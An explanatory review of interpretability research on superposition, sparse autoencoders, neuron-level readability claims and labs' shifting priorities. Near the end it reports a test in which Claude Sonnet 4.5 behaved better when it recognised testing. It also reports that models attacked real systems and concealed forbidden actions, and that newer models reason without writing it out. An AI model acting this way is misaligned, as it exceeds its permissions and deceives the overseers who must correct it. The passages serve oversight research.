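Early results from language models were worse. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) cites two projects from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

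The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. *The Story So Far* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500.

However, overlapping features interfere with one another. Suppose a network uses two neurons to represent five features, whose directions are spaced 72° apart like the points of a five-pointed star. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and ignores any result below 0.5.

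| Feature | Result when only "cat" is active | Result when "cat" and "bread" are active |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Chair | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Bread | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| River | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Violin | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The network recognises a cat alone, but given a cat and bread together, it misses both and detects a chair. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is a reasonable assumption for language, since most texts mention neither cats nor violins. Superposition also works better with thousands of neurons, which leave room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap.

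If networks work like this, there is little point in reading single neurons. In the example, the first neuron is active for cats, chairs and violins, an arbitrary combination.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, a network with two neurons might represent "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both features, but this isn't superposition, because there are as many neurons as features and the two directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere.

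### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate the mixture. It turns a vector of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets E, D, b and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. With five features, an autoencoder might recover the cat, the chair and the rest from the two neurons in the example. The transcoder that Anthropic's researchers used on Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same idea to imitate an MLP.

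Rebuilding a model's activations with an autoencoder loses information that evidently affects the model's predictions. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the original activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting values. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, but with different starting values, shared only about 30% of their 131,000 features. If the features were the model's own units, both autoencoders should have found mostly the same ones.

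Readable features don't prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as interpretable on an automated rating system as those from trained models. This is possible because even random weights give different words different activations, so a feature can respond specifically to one word.

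Sparse autoencoders were also disappointing in practical tests. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on them. They expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar kinds of text better than an ordinary probe, but it generally did not. Attempts to use autoencoders to make models unlearn information also went poorly. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a comparison on 113 datasets and found that autoencoder features gave probes no consistent advantage.

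The DeepMind team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things that researchers did not think to look for. Anthropic researchers also still work on them, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new version in *Circuits Updates* in June.

### Cammarata's case against superposition

Nick Cammarata helped find the original examples of polysemantic neurons at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, the company behind the curvature edit. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread those examples. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) dates the essay to 15 October.

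According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Cammarata has also revised an interpretation of a circuit in InceptionV1, where information about cars appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah took this as a sign that the network was storing "car" in an arbitrary combination of neurons, to be read out later. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit that would show such storage.

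Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements meant to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% were in the improved version, which had the same size and training data.

Further versions covered a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. Instead, their neurons represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for each kind. This is better evidence against superposition than reinterpreting one old neuron, because the two theories predict different results. But it comes from image classifiers and depends on what Cammarata counts as easy to interpret.

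However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that neurons in AlexNet, another early image classifier, gave a less complete and less understandable picture of the network than principal components, which are directions that combine many neurons. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could attribute this result to AlexNet's design.

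Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still look polysemantic result from recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its training history connects these patterns, which might look unrelated in the finished neuron. The example also shows a neuron moving from a string of letters to what an abbreviation stands for.

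### What the 90% counts

The estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from its input x:

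activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The first factor works as a gate, because SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation positive or negative. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, so the positive pole pushes the stream towards w and the negative pole pushes it away. A neuron with one function at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two readable poles, although older studies might have called it polysemantic.

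The result also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata treats these as variations of one job, but someone with a stricter idea of "one job" could count three. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures. Errors can also lower the measured share. An auditing tool recorded an unrelated job for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text and missed that the neuron was predicting the word "boat".

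Cammarata warns against giving much weight to a single score, and included one only because early readers of the essay felt lost without it. The gap between 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 is partly due to a change in what researchers count. Better tools and different models may explain the rest, but nobody has scored the same neurons by both standards.

### Testing the descriptions

A person can find a pattern in almost any collection of texts, so a description is worth more if it predicts something. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), which Goodfire published on 10 November 2026, tested whether descriptions do this in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its MLP layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

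They first tested how many neurons matter for each token. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would reduce the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, since the weak ones have little effect even combined.

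The researchers then grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they occurred in, rather than by how similar the texts looked. Most neurons had a single function, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had several, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A separate model used only these descriptions to do three tasks:

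- It judged whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It estimated the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and putting in the estimated values undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.
- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

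The first result is the weakest evidence, even though it sounds the most impressive, because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "American places" would be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a recipe or a football report, but not from a passage about Utah. In the harder token-by-token test, the descriptions left out about a quarter of what mattered, even though the researchers tested only strong activations.

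### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, studied the effects of neurons as well as what activates them. They used the Jacobian lens to find which words a neuron's output makes a model more likely to produce.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to say "John". The questions are otherwise unrelated, and an automated description of what activates the neuron omits this shared effect on the output.

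Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so the first does not confirm the second. The "John" neuron passes Shone and Dunlap's test easily, but whether it has one function or two depends on whether "saying John" counts as a function. A neuron can also add only multiples of one fixed vector, so its output has less room to mix concepts than the texts that activate it do.

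They also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which had been one of the arguments against studying neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. The model may therefore reach a stored fact by several routes, each of which researchers can read, rather than through a single entry in a lookup table.

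In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text did so better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study methods for making a model forget dangerous information. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

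### Other models

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two of them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. A label for neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of one model therefore doesn't apply to the neuron in the same position in a separately trained model. It can still apply in a fine-tuned version of the same model, since Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons already had.

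General findings might carry over to other models even if labels do not. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in language models need no more neurons than autoencoder features, which removes one reason for training an autoencoder. In a later essay, Cammarata reports similar results for neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

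*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the rise in Goodfire's study. The table shows four families of ordinary models, which have no router.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
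|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number rose because larger models have many more neurons. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result. Larger models are sparser, as Goodfire's account would suggest, but explaining a single token in the largest Gemma would still mean accounting for 286,000 neurons.

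The 7.8% that Goodfire's researchers kept also looks unusually low beside these shares. Their model has one expert that is always on, which they left untouched. With that expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. (When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough.)

Routers may make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert mostly tokens of one kind, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in a few of those tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It has not tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

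None of this tests the 90% figure, because the number of neurons a model needs doesn't determine whether those neurons are readable. inneratom-ai plans to study the labels next.

### Naming parts and explaining a model

*Media Monitor* reports that some researchers saw the essay as a major moment in the history of science, while others were unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the outlook for interpretability. According to IBTimes UK, he also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and objected that the essay gives outsiders a false impression of the field.

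Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because the first figure is about what single neurons respond to and the second is about how models work. In the modular addition network, for example, researchers could describe most of the units but still disagreed about what the units did together.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which form roughly 890 billion pairs. A team that had labelled 90% of the neurons and worked out how the neurons in 89 million pairs affect each other would have covered 0.01% of the pairs. Hilton was not counting pairs, and most of them probably matter very little. But researchers cannot tell from a label such as "Colorado" whether the model will go on to name Denver, change the subject or refuse to answer. They also need to know which other neurons are active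 and what later layers do with the result.

Cammarata concedes part of this. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata thinks some readers have taken the claims too far and considers the importance of combinations of neurons an open question. If the 90% figure holds up, researchers can start from the network itself instead of an imperfect copy. They could also build attribution graphs without the errors that a transcoder introduces, though they would still have to trace the graphs.

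### Why two laboratories changed their aims

By the time the essay appeared, Nanda's team at DeepMind, one of the leading interpretability teams, had given up on explaining whole models. It announced in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda says the reasons include disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, both the team's own and other people's. Most existing methods also struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, such as large models reasoning at length and acting in complicated environments.

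Sparse autoencoders contributed to the disappointment. For months, the team had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with few features. Those scores improved, but nobody could say what a given reconstruction error meant for understanding a model. The team now recommends choosing a task with a measurable result, such as finding a hidden goal that researchers have trained into a model, and trying simple methods first.

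Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the rest of the model worked.

The DeepMind team says that full reverse-engineering remains far out of reach, but does not call it impossible. Nanda has been blunter elsewhere. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, describes Nanda's warning that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

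Some researchers objected to the change. One commenter on the announcement argued that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries by estimating how useful they would be, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes how models think at other levels of detail.

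Lindsey stresses the need to find out what models are doing now. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. A model's written reasoning may become less informative, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so. For these investigations, a few neurons or directions that reliably reveal a hidden intention may be more useful than labels for a million others.
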